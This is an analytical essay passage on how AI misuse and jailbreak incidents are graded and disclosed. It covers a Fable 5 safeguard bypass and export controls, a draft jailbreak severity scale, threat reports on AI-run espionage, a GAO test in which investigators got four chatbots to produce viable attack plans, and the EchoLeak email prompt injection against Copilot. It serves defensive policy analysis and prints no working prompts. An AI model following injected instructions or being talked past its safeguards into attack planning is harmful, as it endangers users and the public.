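This is good evidence that the contents of Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence that the bypass gave them nothing new, because the researchers tested it on easy targets. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by founder Katie Moussouris, explains that they used open-source code with catalogued vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted some. Such targets can show whether a model will agree to look for vulnerabilities, but not whether the same prompts would make Fable 5 find something that only a Mythos-level model can find.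 Anthropic wrote that the technique exposed no such ability, but the comparison it published covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

Moussouris said the prompts were ordinary defensive requests, and she also denied that anyone had bypassed a safeguard. Anthropic had shown her the report privately, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. She added that the researchers had needed several manual steps to get their results. Kahn (2026), Fortune's AI editor, reports that she thought the technique was easy and that Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it.

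More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the paper. She had read it, but at Anthropic's invitation. Nobody with access to the paper seems to have argued the government's side in public.

On June 26, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, still described the severity of the bypass as contested. The same day, the Commerce Department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Lutnick cited the diversion risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.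 The word "now" leaves open whether the risk had fallen or had always been small. In July, the official in charge of export controls told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But the new classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and these then go to the weaker Opus 4.8. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complained that she had predicted this, and that attackers had kept using GPT-5.5 and other capable models throughout.

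Anthropic's results make the classifier hard to justify on security grounds. If the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, blocking it protects nobody and hinders honest programmers. The classifier makes sense if the technique could have done more than the report showed, or if Anthropic needed to satisfy the government.

### The draft severity scale

The two sides had no agreed way to grade a jailbreak. While Fable 5 was offline, Anthropic began drafting one with Google and other partners, and published an early version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, on July 2. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Graders score a jailbreak on four axes that come from Anthropic. *Anthropic造了套AI越狱「刑法」！你的请求，四种死法* (2026), a Chinese press report by 新智元, lists the points.

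| Axis | What it measures | Points | Scores lowest | Scores highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | 0 to 4 | Weaker models or public tools do the same | Expert-level output, or a big saving of time for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | 0 to 2 | A single vulnerability | Many different offensive tasks |
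| Ease of weaponization | How little effort turns the known jailbreak into a working attack | 0 to 2 | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the jailbreak | 0 to 2 | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder who keeps it secret | Already public, or as good as public |

The points add up to a total between 0 and 10, which determines the level. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 without scoring the other axes.

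The resulting level is a minimum, which graders may raise but not lower. They might raise it if one output is dangerous enough by itself (such as an unknown critical vulnerability in widely used software), if a fix is unlikely soon, or if the jailbreak is worse when combined with another. A company therefore can't argue down a bad score, but someone still has to choose the points, and a zero for capability gain decides the level before this rule applies.

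Anthropic illustrated capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021 and affected an enormous amount of software. It imagined a jailbroken model finding Log4Shell on three occasions:

- In December 2021, when no other tool could find it, an ordinary user gets the model to reveal it: CJS-4.
- At the same date, an expert tester gets the same result with elaborate prompting: CJS-2.
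- Today, when every scanner detects it: CJS-0.

The model behaves essentially the same way each time, so the drop to zero comes entirely from better tools. 新智元 attributes the gap between the two 2021 cases to the expert's existing knowledge, but Anthropic assumed in both that nothing else could find Log4Shell, so the capability gain should be similar. If the gain and the breadth are both similar, the difference between medium and critical must come mostly from how easy the jailbreak is to use and to obtain, both of which publication affects.

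### One jailbreak before and after publication

In a hypothetical case, a specialist spends four months finding a jailbreak, K-7, that makes a commercial chatbot search business software for certain vulnerabilities. Public tools find the same vulnerabilities, but slowly, so K-7 scores 2 out of 4 for capability gain. It works on several kinds of software but only for one type of task, so it scores 1 for breadth. It takes some skill to use, so it scores 1 for ease of weaponization. Only the specialist and the developer know about it, so it scores 0 for discoverability.

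*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a middle level of discoverability for jailbreaks that testers can find with standard effort. A report that disclosed K-7's class would probably move K-7 to that level.

| What the public report contains | Gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing, or only K-7's label and effect | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
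| The class of method | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| A full explanation of the method | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Finished prompts | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |

K-7 itself is the same in the last row, but its total has risen from 4 to 7 because of what the author printed. The last point of that increase is debatable, because Anthropic scores ease of weaponization from the moment an attacker has the "recipe", and a strict grader would say the recipe always included the prompts. But a reader with finished prompts needs less skill than a reader with an explanation, and the axis is supposed to measure the skill needed.

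If the developer had kept K-7 secret for a year, and free models could by then find these vulnerabilities just as quickly, the capability gain would be zero. The author could then publish everything without raising the level above CJS-0, at least on this scale.

The useful number for an author is how much publication would raise the score, because a high score alone doesn't settle whether to withhold. Mitchell mentions one of Anthropic's examples, a publicly shared prompt that disables safeguards across many offensive tasks and scores CJS-4. Repeating that prompt in a threat report would leave its score unchanged, although the report might still draw attention to it. The Fable 5 bypass would have scored zero whether or not it was published. Publishing matters most for a jailbreak that was hard to find and gives expert-level help, which is also the kind people are likely to be proudest of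 finding.

Because the levels are exponential, the same rise in score adds more harm when the starting score is higher. If every two points made a jailbreak five times as harmful, a two-point rise from publication would take one that scored 2 from 5 units of harm to 25. The same rise would take one that scored 6 from 125 units to 625, which is 25 times as much added harm.

A report that contains no jailbreaks can also make them easier to find. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated way of searching for jailbreaks, and CNAS credits it with a new era of easier discovery. The institute's testers may have worked quickly against GPT-5.5 that April partly because they had invented the method, but if CNAS is right, publishing it made jailbreaks that nobody had found yet easier to discover. A scale that grades one jailbreak at a time doesn't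 capture this effect.

The scale also doesn't account well for repairs. A blocked jailbreak presumably gives no capability gain on the repaired model, but the breadth axis counts targets and tasks, not other companies' models. Inception would get no extra points for working on eight services. An author who relied on the score alone might publish the prompts after one company's fix while they still worked on other companies' models.

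### Developers as their own graders

Anthropic drafted the scale when its strongest sales argument was that the Fable 5 bypass was trivial, and the scale supports that argument. 新智元 points out that the company writes the rules and stands to gain the most from them. A low grade helps a developer keep its model on sale, and if regulators adopt the scale, grades could determine when they intervene. Most of the companies helping to draft it sell AI models or build products on them.

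*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, likens this to software vendors maintaining the scoring system for their own vulnerabilities. The usual system for software, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), belongs to FIRST, which also runs the Traffic Light Protocol. The writer wants a similar body to run the jailbreak scale and favours OWASP, a security non-profit with its own AI scoring project. The writer discloses being a founding member of that project.

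CNAS proposes that the government's AI testing centre and the National Security Agency receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on other companies' models, grade them and authorise any public disclosure. Its four grading axes are universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Unlocks and diffusion roughly match capability gain and discoverability. Depth, which Anthropic's scale lacks, distinguishes a jailbreak that works for one question from one that survives a long conversation or a long agent task, a difference that matters more as people give models more work.

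A government grader would have no product to protect, but the Fable 5 case gives reason to doubt its independence. The Commerce Department acted within a day of receiving Amazon's report, and the administration had already clashed with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Officials who had just shut down a model would have had their own reasons to give the jailbreak a high grade.

An independent party could check the most important score, capability gain, because anyone with the prompts can test them on weaker models. If Anthropic tells officials about significant jailbreaks, as it has promised, the government could repeat the test. Breadth is nearly as easy to check. The other scores depend more on judgment, and experts may disagree. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated uplift from AI in two rounds with a discussion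 in between, and their confidence still varied greatly. When developers dispute the severity of FAR.AI's findings, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they do, with a shared scale they would at least have to name the score they disagree with.

Even a grade assigned honestly would not account for where the model is running. Resilient Cyber contrasts a customer-service chatbot with an agent that has access to a company's production systems, where the same jailbreak could do far more damage. Security teams spent years fixing software in order of CVSS scores, which ignore such differences, and the US government recently stopped requiring its agencies to work that way.

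### A baseline that other companies move

Measuring uplift against other models makes each company's score depend on its competitors' safeguards. In July FAR.AI tested how much it would cost to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test, while SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. The AI Security Institute got past GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards the same month, so withstanding this test does not guarantee that a model's safeguards will hold elsewhere.

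An attacker with $300 could therefore get whatever help Grok or Gemini would give. A jailbreak of Fable 5 that gave the same help would add little, so a grader who counted those models as available tools would score it low. Any developer could then play down its own failures by pointing to a model with weaker safeguards. That excuse is no better than the one Shevlane and Dafoe rejected, that another researcher would soon publish the same thing.

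When a jailbreak gives a reader no more than a competitor's model already gives, a low severity score is right for an author deciding what to print, because the prompts are not worth much effort to conceal. Scoring jailbreaks relative to other models causes trouble when officials or customers take a low score as evidence that a model's safeguards are good enough.

Graders also have to decide which attackers they have in mind. Anthropic gives its top score for capability gain to help that is useful to experts, and a lower score to help that only novices need. That suits a government worried about foreign intelligence services, which employ experts. It suits fraud and extortion less well, because thousands of beginners with mediocre malware could do more damage than one expert working slightly faster, and a service like Kriminal could supply them with it. An author who withheld only what helps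 experts would still publish much that helps beginners.

### Biology and chemistry

Anthropic wrote the scale for cyberattacks, where using public tools as the baseline works best. The Log4Shell jailbreak scores zero today because scanners detect the vulnerability, but defenders can also use those scanners to find and repair it, so the danger fell along with the uplift. If the instructions for making a nerve agent became public, the uplift from repeating them would also fall to zero, but nobody would be any safer. In chemistry, a score of zero could therefore describe either a harmless answer or one that repeats dangerous public instructions.

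The answers are also more dangerous relative to the jailbreak in biology than in cybersecurity. Anthropic lets graders raise the level when a single output is severe enough on its own, which is an exception in cybersecurity but could be the usual case in biology. One correct answer about a pathogen may matter more than how many other questions the jailbreak works on. OpenAI's biological bounty, which requires answers to five questions, measures a jailbreak's breadth but not how much any answer would help an attacker.

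In biology, though, an answer does less by itself. An attacker can run code immediately, but a biological recipe also requires materials, equipment and manual skill. Ease of weaponization, as Anthropic defines it, measures skill with language models, so it would leave out these requirements. A biological version of the scale would need an axis for the remaining physical work, which CSIS recommends recording.

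Capability gain is also harder to test for pathogens than for software. Amazon's researchers could plant vulnerabilities in harmless code and see whether the model found them, but nobody can safely check a pathogen recipe by following it, and CSIS notes that safe tests cannot fully reproduce advanced laboratories. Graders would have to ask several models for the dangerous answer and have specialists compare the results on paper, which would create several copies of the information they are trying to contain.

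*JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes a scoring system from the AI security group 0DIN that doesn't compare an answer with what attackers already have. The system covers chemical and biological threats, illicit drugs and other subjects. It gives each answer between 0 and 100 points for the amount of prohibited content, then combines the results into a score out of ten. This is quicker than making the comparison and doesn't depend on what other models can do. But a model that recited a chemistry textbook could score highly without helping anybody who has the textbook, so the score is of little use in deciding what a report should withhold.

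Publishing a biological grade could itself provide uplift. Someone who gets a recipe from a chatbot usually can't tell whether it is right, and a notice that experts gave the jailbreak four points for capability gain would give them reason to trust it. After hearing that a question about bee flatulence had set off a bioweapons filter, Moussouris made a similar point in jest, saying that whether a model refuses is probably itself a leak. Reports could print the grades of cyber jailbreaks in full. For biological ones, the public version should probably give the overall level at most, and only the people who test the repair should see the score for capability gain.

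## What is learned when the details are left out

Cutting a detail from a misuse report also keeps it from people who would have used it to prevent harm. Published accounts differ in what they leave out, so researchers can compare what readers can still learn from each.

### What defenders get from threat reports

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed a spying campaign that the company detected in mid-September 2025 to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labels GTG-1002. Anthropic believed AI had orchestrated the campaign and called it a "fundamental shift". Other AI developers could take this as a warning to look for customers who hand whole operations to AI agents, and the warning seems to have been sound. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen the same method in every class of attacker it investigated, from state agencies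 to individuals. It pointed out that free tools now reproduce much of it, so the method's spread is weak evidence of whether the report gave anyone the idea.

The accusation against China is harder for readers to use. Anthropic called the group state-sponsored in 2025 and called the campaign "suspected" state-sponsored in 2026, which may be only a change of wording. Outsiders can judge an attribution only by comparing their own records with the attackers' servers, tools and targets. If a company withholds that evidence, a foreign ministry has to take the company's word for an accusation against a government.

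A security team needs indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack that it can search for in its own records, such as file fingerprints, server addresses and domain names. Without them, a ministry that reads about a spying campaign learns that it may have been a victim but not how to check.

Anthropic's September 2026 report gives defenders much more information about GTG-20006, a group it links to Russian espionage. It names five pieces of malware for Windows, one for Android and one for iPhones, and has a heading for indicators. It cites a July report from Microsoft on how the group stole data from hotel guests over Wi-Fi. It also connects the group to one that other organisations had already described, so a specialist can compare the accounts.

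The account leaves out the group's prompts, how the group got past Claude's safeguards, whether it needed to, and how Anthropic noticed the group. It mostly describes what the group did with "AI" and mentions Claude by name only a couple of times, so readers can't tell how much of the work Claude did and how much other tools did. Another AI developer would want to know this, because the same group may be its customer too.

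The case also suggests that indicators such as malware fingerprints are becoming less useful. The group's AI agents checked whether security products were detecting its malware, and if so rebuilt it until they no longer did. A published fingerprint might therefore be out of date within days, although a ministry could still use it to find an old break-in. Descriptions of how the group behaved, such as how it kept its access to stolen accounts, should stay useful for longer, but they would also help a copycat more than a fingerprint would. If attackers can replace their tools this quickly, leaving the method out of a report hurts defenders more than it used to.

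Another part of the report covers criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. Anthropic printed one operator's aliases and the web address of a shop for stolen payment cards, but identified the victims only by type, such as an airline or an energy company. The airline's systems held tens of millions of passenger records. Passengers can't tell from the report whether theirs were among them, and journalists can't check whether the airline told its customers. Naming the airline might have invited further attacks before it had repaired its systems, so the omission is probably right for a while, but that reason no longer applies once the repairs are done.

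Anthropic was more open about rival companies. *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (The Next Web, 2026) called the report the company's most detailed account of Claude misuse and noted that it names Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese laboratories Anthropic accuses of copying its models. The names may be useful to officials, but publishing them also helps Anthropic as a competitor. Outsiders who cannot see the evidence will find it hard to tell which mattered more to Anthropic.

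The report also contains evidence for the other side of the argument. One of the ShinyHunters suspects seemed to be collecting security reports submitted to bug bounty programmes to study targets. The suspect also claimed to have earned bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies while extorting them.

Publishing every detail would still leave some questions about these cases unanswered. Anthropic tries to measure uplift as the extra speed, scale and depth that attackers got from AI. In one theft, the attackers took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. Outsiders could check those figures against the complete logs, but the logs would not show how long a competent thief with ordinary scripts would have taken. Without that number, nobody can calculate the uplift.

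### Counting accounts instead of describing them

A company can also publish patterns from many cases. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and summarised what it had seen each one do. It concluded that high-risk users now differed from low-risk ones in orchestration, meaning roughly how well they got AI to carry out the stages of an attack together, and no longer in technical skill. The company then extended its monitoring to the high-risk behaviour it had found.

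Such an analysis is of very little use to a copycat, but another developer can act on it. It also corrects an impression that threat reports create. Anthropic wrote that the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse", but a legislator who read only that report might think most misuse involves spies.

However, the analysis covers only the people Anthropic caught. It misses skilled attackers who avoided detection, the group for whom skill might still make a difference. Readers also can't tell whether someone else would have sorted the accounts the same way. An outside team could test this by reclassifying 50 of the summaries under a secrecy agreement and publishing only how often it agreed with Anthropic, which would reveal nothing about any attack.

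### The GAO's test of four chatbots

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, faced the same choices when it wrote about safeguards its own staff had bypassed. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) is dated October 16, and GAO released it to the public on November 18.

In spring 2026, GAO investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned two of them to a scenario about a bomb meant to cause mass casualties and the other two to an attack on the electrical grid. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the GAO report, describes the procedure. The investigators posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They began with prompts prepared from published sources, and all four chatbots refused. The investigators then improvised and got past the safeguards with what GAO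 called "common safeguard-bypassing techniques". They had allotted 24 working hours for each chatbot and needed fewer than 12.

GAO published a table showing whether each chatbot suggested a method, place and time for the attack, whether its safeguards reacted, and whether the investigators got past them. It left out the bypass techniques. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO redacted specific results and information about the models to prevent misuse. GAO published one chatbot's attack timeline with redactions, modified an image and simulated a map that the chatbots had made. It called the chatbots Platforms A to D and did not reveal which was which.

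GAO published an assessment of the chatbots' answers instead of the full answers. Its investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and an official at an association of electric companies, visited suggested locations and checked whether buying the materials would trigger a report to the authorities. They judged a plan viable if a person would probably be able to carry it out. They also published mistakes in the chatbots' answers. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) mentions roads in the wrong place and high walls that would have hidden the targets. This assessment is a good substitute for printing the plans, because readers would trust a bomb squad commander's judgment of the danger more than their own. GAO could not check every step, partly for safety reasons.

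The redacted report was enough to get a political response. Senator Maggie Hassan, who had asked for it and will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January, promised that one of her first hearings would be about AI risks. But writing a law about safeguards also requires some idea of how often they fail and why.

The report gives less evidence than it could have about how often the chatbots give way, because GAO ran the experiment only once with each one, not because of the redactions. One success in one attempt is weak evidence about any single product, since even a chatbot that gives way to only 5% of such attempts could produce that result. Four successes out of four are stronger evidence about the group. If each chatbot gave way 47% of the time, all four would do so in about 5% of such experiments (0.47^4), so the true rate is probably higher than 47%. Ten attempts on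 each chatbot would have told legislators much more, and GAO could have published the counts without helping anyone misuse the chatbots.

Readers lost little by not knowing which chatbot was Platform A. GAO named all four chatbots and reported that all four had failed. Each was tested only once, and the tests used two different scenarios, so readers could not have ranked the chatbots fairly even if they had known which was which.

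The redactions matter more in a disagreement with OpenAI. According to Brinsa, the company reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found that three fell short of its current policy. More than 99% passed, yet GAO came away with a plan it considered viable. Both findings can be right. If each answer independently had a 0.9% chance of breaking the policy, a conversation of 325 answers would contain at least one such answer about 95% of the time. Answers that look acceptable one by one could also add up to a plan. Somebody has to read the conversation in order to decide which explanation is correct. The explanations call for different repairs, and fixing three bad answers is much easier than teaching a system to notice where a long conversation is heading.

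Mascaro reports that Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify GAO's findings. GAO shared findings with the companies on request, so restricted sharing was possible in principle. A developer that cannot match a finding to particular conversations will struggle to fix the problem.

Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models. This reply is hard to assess without information about the models, because customers can't tell whether they are still using the version that failed. The redaction does not seem to protect much, since GAO had already told attackers that common techniques worked on four named products, and version numbers would have shortened their search only slightly.

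Outsiders also can't repeat the test on newer models without the prompts. GAO still could, and it would only need to publish whether it got past the safeguards again and how long that took. If it did this before the hearings, senators would know whether the companies' assurances of improvement were justified.

Some of the details GAO left in may have been less useful to the public than those it took out. GAO included one chatbot's suggestions for avoiding police attention, which ABC News repeated, but omitted the model versions. The public gains almost nothing from knowing the suggestions, whereas people could have learned something about the products they use from the model versions.

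The public summary of GAO's report also claims that the chatbots provided uplift by turning information that was not new into viable plans within hours rather than weeks or months. Publishing the plans would not have settled whether that is right. A better test would be to have a second team try to write the same plans with only a search engine, and GAO could publish the difference in time taken without publishing either team's work.

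### What public databases contain

Many incident researchers work mainly from public databases. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor take their incidents from news articles. An entry about a jailbreak can therefore contain only what a journalist learned and chose to print. The databases do not hold logs of what the AI system did, or details of how its developer built it and what tools it used. Even a database that accepts submissions rarely receives such material, because companies don't have to submit it and some of it is sensitive.

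The entries are useful for counting incidents across many companies by sector, type of risk, type of harm and whether the system was already in use. They are much less useful for identifying causes. For example, the AI Incident Database attributes a Korean chatbot's offensive remarks about minority groups to "distributional bias". Ezell and colleagues argue that with more information, an analyst could identify a correctable cause, such as poor instructions to the people who rated a model's answers during training. They also cite two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle. Unexpected braking contributed to one and a misidentified stop sign to the other, but a coarse classification would treat them as the same kind of failure.

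The ShinyHunters cases show how this could happen with misuse. The attackers stole one victim's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A database would probably record that criminals had used an AI model for hacking, just as it would for the breach of the Mexican agencies. But better protection against jailbreaks would not have stopped the theft of the key. Stopping the attackers required the victim's software supplier to guard the key properly, or the AI company to notice that a customer had suddenly started hacking.

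Coarse categories can still work if they describe causes as well as harms. A field for how the attacker got access, with choices such as "own account", "stolen key" and "bought from a reseller", would distinguish the two cases without revealing a method. Unlike a free narrative, fixed choices also leave no room for someone to accidentally type in a working prompt. But someone has to think of the choices in advance, and a new kind of misuse will be recorded as "other". Database staff could read a short private narrative for those entries and add a new category when several look alike.

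### What analysts need to find a cause

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of incidents involving AI agents into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built and trained the agent. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind. An investigator needs activity logs, documentation of the system and information about its tools to tell these causes apart.

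Ezell and colleagues' main example is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email. An email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private information without any action by the user. Researchers reported the weakness and Microsoft fixed it. The public notices explain what happened but not why Copilot followed the instructions. It may have misidentified them as the user's own, or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Ezell and colleagues write that investigators would need the logs, the model's written reasoning and a record of changes to Copilot's defences to determine which happened and judge whether the fix was adequate.

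EchoLeak was an attack on an AI system's user, but the same uncertainty affects jailbreaks. A model may help a criminal because it doesn't recognise the request as harmful, or because it recognises the harm and complies anyway. More examples of disguised requests might fix the first problem but do little for the second. A public report that gives only a jailbreak's class and effect will usually fit either explanation. The model's written reasoning might help an investigator tell which explanation is right, although it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

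Ezell and colleagues suggest that an incident report contain redacted logs, the exact model version, and basic facts about the tools, while the company keeps the complete records for investigators. Their redactions mainly protect private and proprietary information, which is a problem in cases of misuse. They give tool outputs that reveal nothing about the user as an example of what is safe to include, but in a computer break-in, such an output might be a list of weak points in a hospital's network. Removing only the personal data would leave that list, the most dangerous part of the report, in place.

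A company that withholds a detail and plans to reconsider in two years also has to keep the records for two years, or the omission becomes permanent. In 2025, Anthropic by default stored the inputs and outputs of organisations that used its models for 30 days, and those of detected violations for up to two years. Some approved customers had agreements under which it normally stored nothing. So an investigator asking a year later might find records of a banned account, but probably not of misuse that nobody noticed. Pustozerova and colleagues raise a similar problem with the EU AI Act, which requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months. An attacker who tampers with an agent's memory little by little might go unnoticed for longer than that.

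Even with good records, it is unclear who should analyze them. Incident databases allow comparisons across companies but don't contain the logs. Companies have logs only for their own systems and have little incentive to publish what they find. Regulators could require the information from every company, but Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may lack the expertise to use it, and that nothing currently ensures that private investigations lead to public accountability. They propose releasing part of the data or regularly reporting trends to an oversight body.

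### Removing one layer at a time

The layers of a misuse report differ in how much a reader loses with each, and in whether something safer can take its place.

| Layer left out | Who loses most | What they can no longer do | Partial substitute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| That it happened | Everyone outside the company | Count the incident or ask about it | Regular totals by type of misuse |
| Who did it | Other AI companies, people judging an accusation | Recognise the same customer, check the attribution | A code name in public, account details in private |
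| The harm | Victims, legislators | Find out whether they were affected, judge how serious it was | The type of victim and the number of records |
| The class of method | Other developers, safety researchers | Test their own models for the same weakness | A private report to developers and vetted researchers |
| The exact inputs | Outside testers | Repeat the test or see whether a repair has lasted | The model version, number of attempts and success rate, with a later retest |
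| The model's outputs | Anyone estimating uplift | Judge whether the answers would have helped | An outside expert's assessment |
| The defence | Other developers, customers | Copy what worked, judge whether the company acted quickly | Dates of detection, ban and repair |

The public usually loses little when a report leaves out the inputs and outputs, provided that it includes substitutes for them. Most readers of GAO's report could not have used 325 answers from a chatbot, but they could use the bomb squad commander's opinion and the fact that the job took less than 12 hours. Leaving out both the answers and any assessment of them would have been much worse, because readers could not have told whether the answers were a workable plan or a list of clichés.

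Leaving out the class of method loses more than leaving out other details, because other developers then don't know what to test. A private report solves this for the large developers, but it probably won't reach a graduate student who might have noticed that three jailbreaks of different companies' models exploit the same weakness.

Leaving out how misuse was caught does more harm than it seems to, because readers cannot tell whether the company was skilled or lucky. If Anthropic caught GTG-20006 with a filter that flags a certain kind of behaviour, other companies could build the same filter. If another organisation tipped Anthropic off, other companies would do better to improve their contacts. Anthropic could say which of these happened, without describing the filter, and give attackers hardly any help.

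How credible these substitutes are also depends on who supplies them. GAO doesn't sell a chatbot, so its assessment of the four plans is easier to accept than OpenAI's count of three bad answers in 325, though GAO's investigators may also have made mistakes. OpenAI's figure would be more credible if an independent examiner read the 325 answers and published a second count, without publishing the answers themselves.
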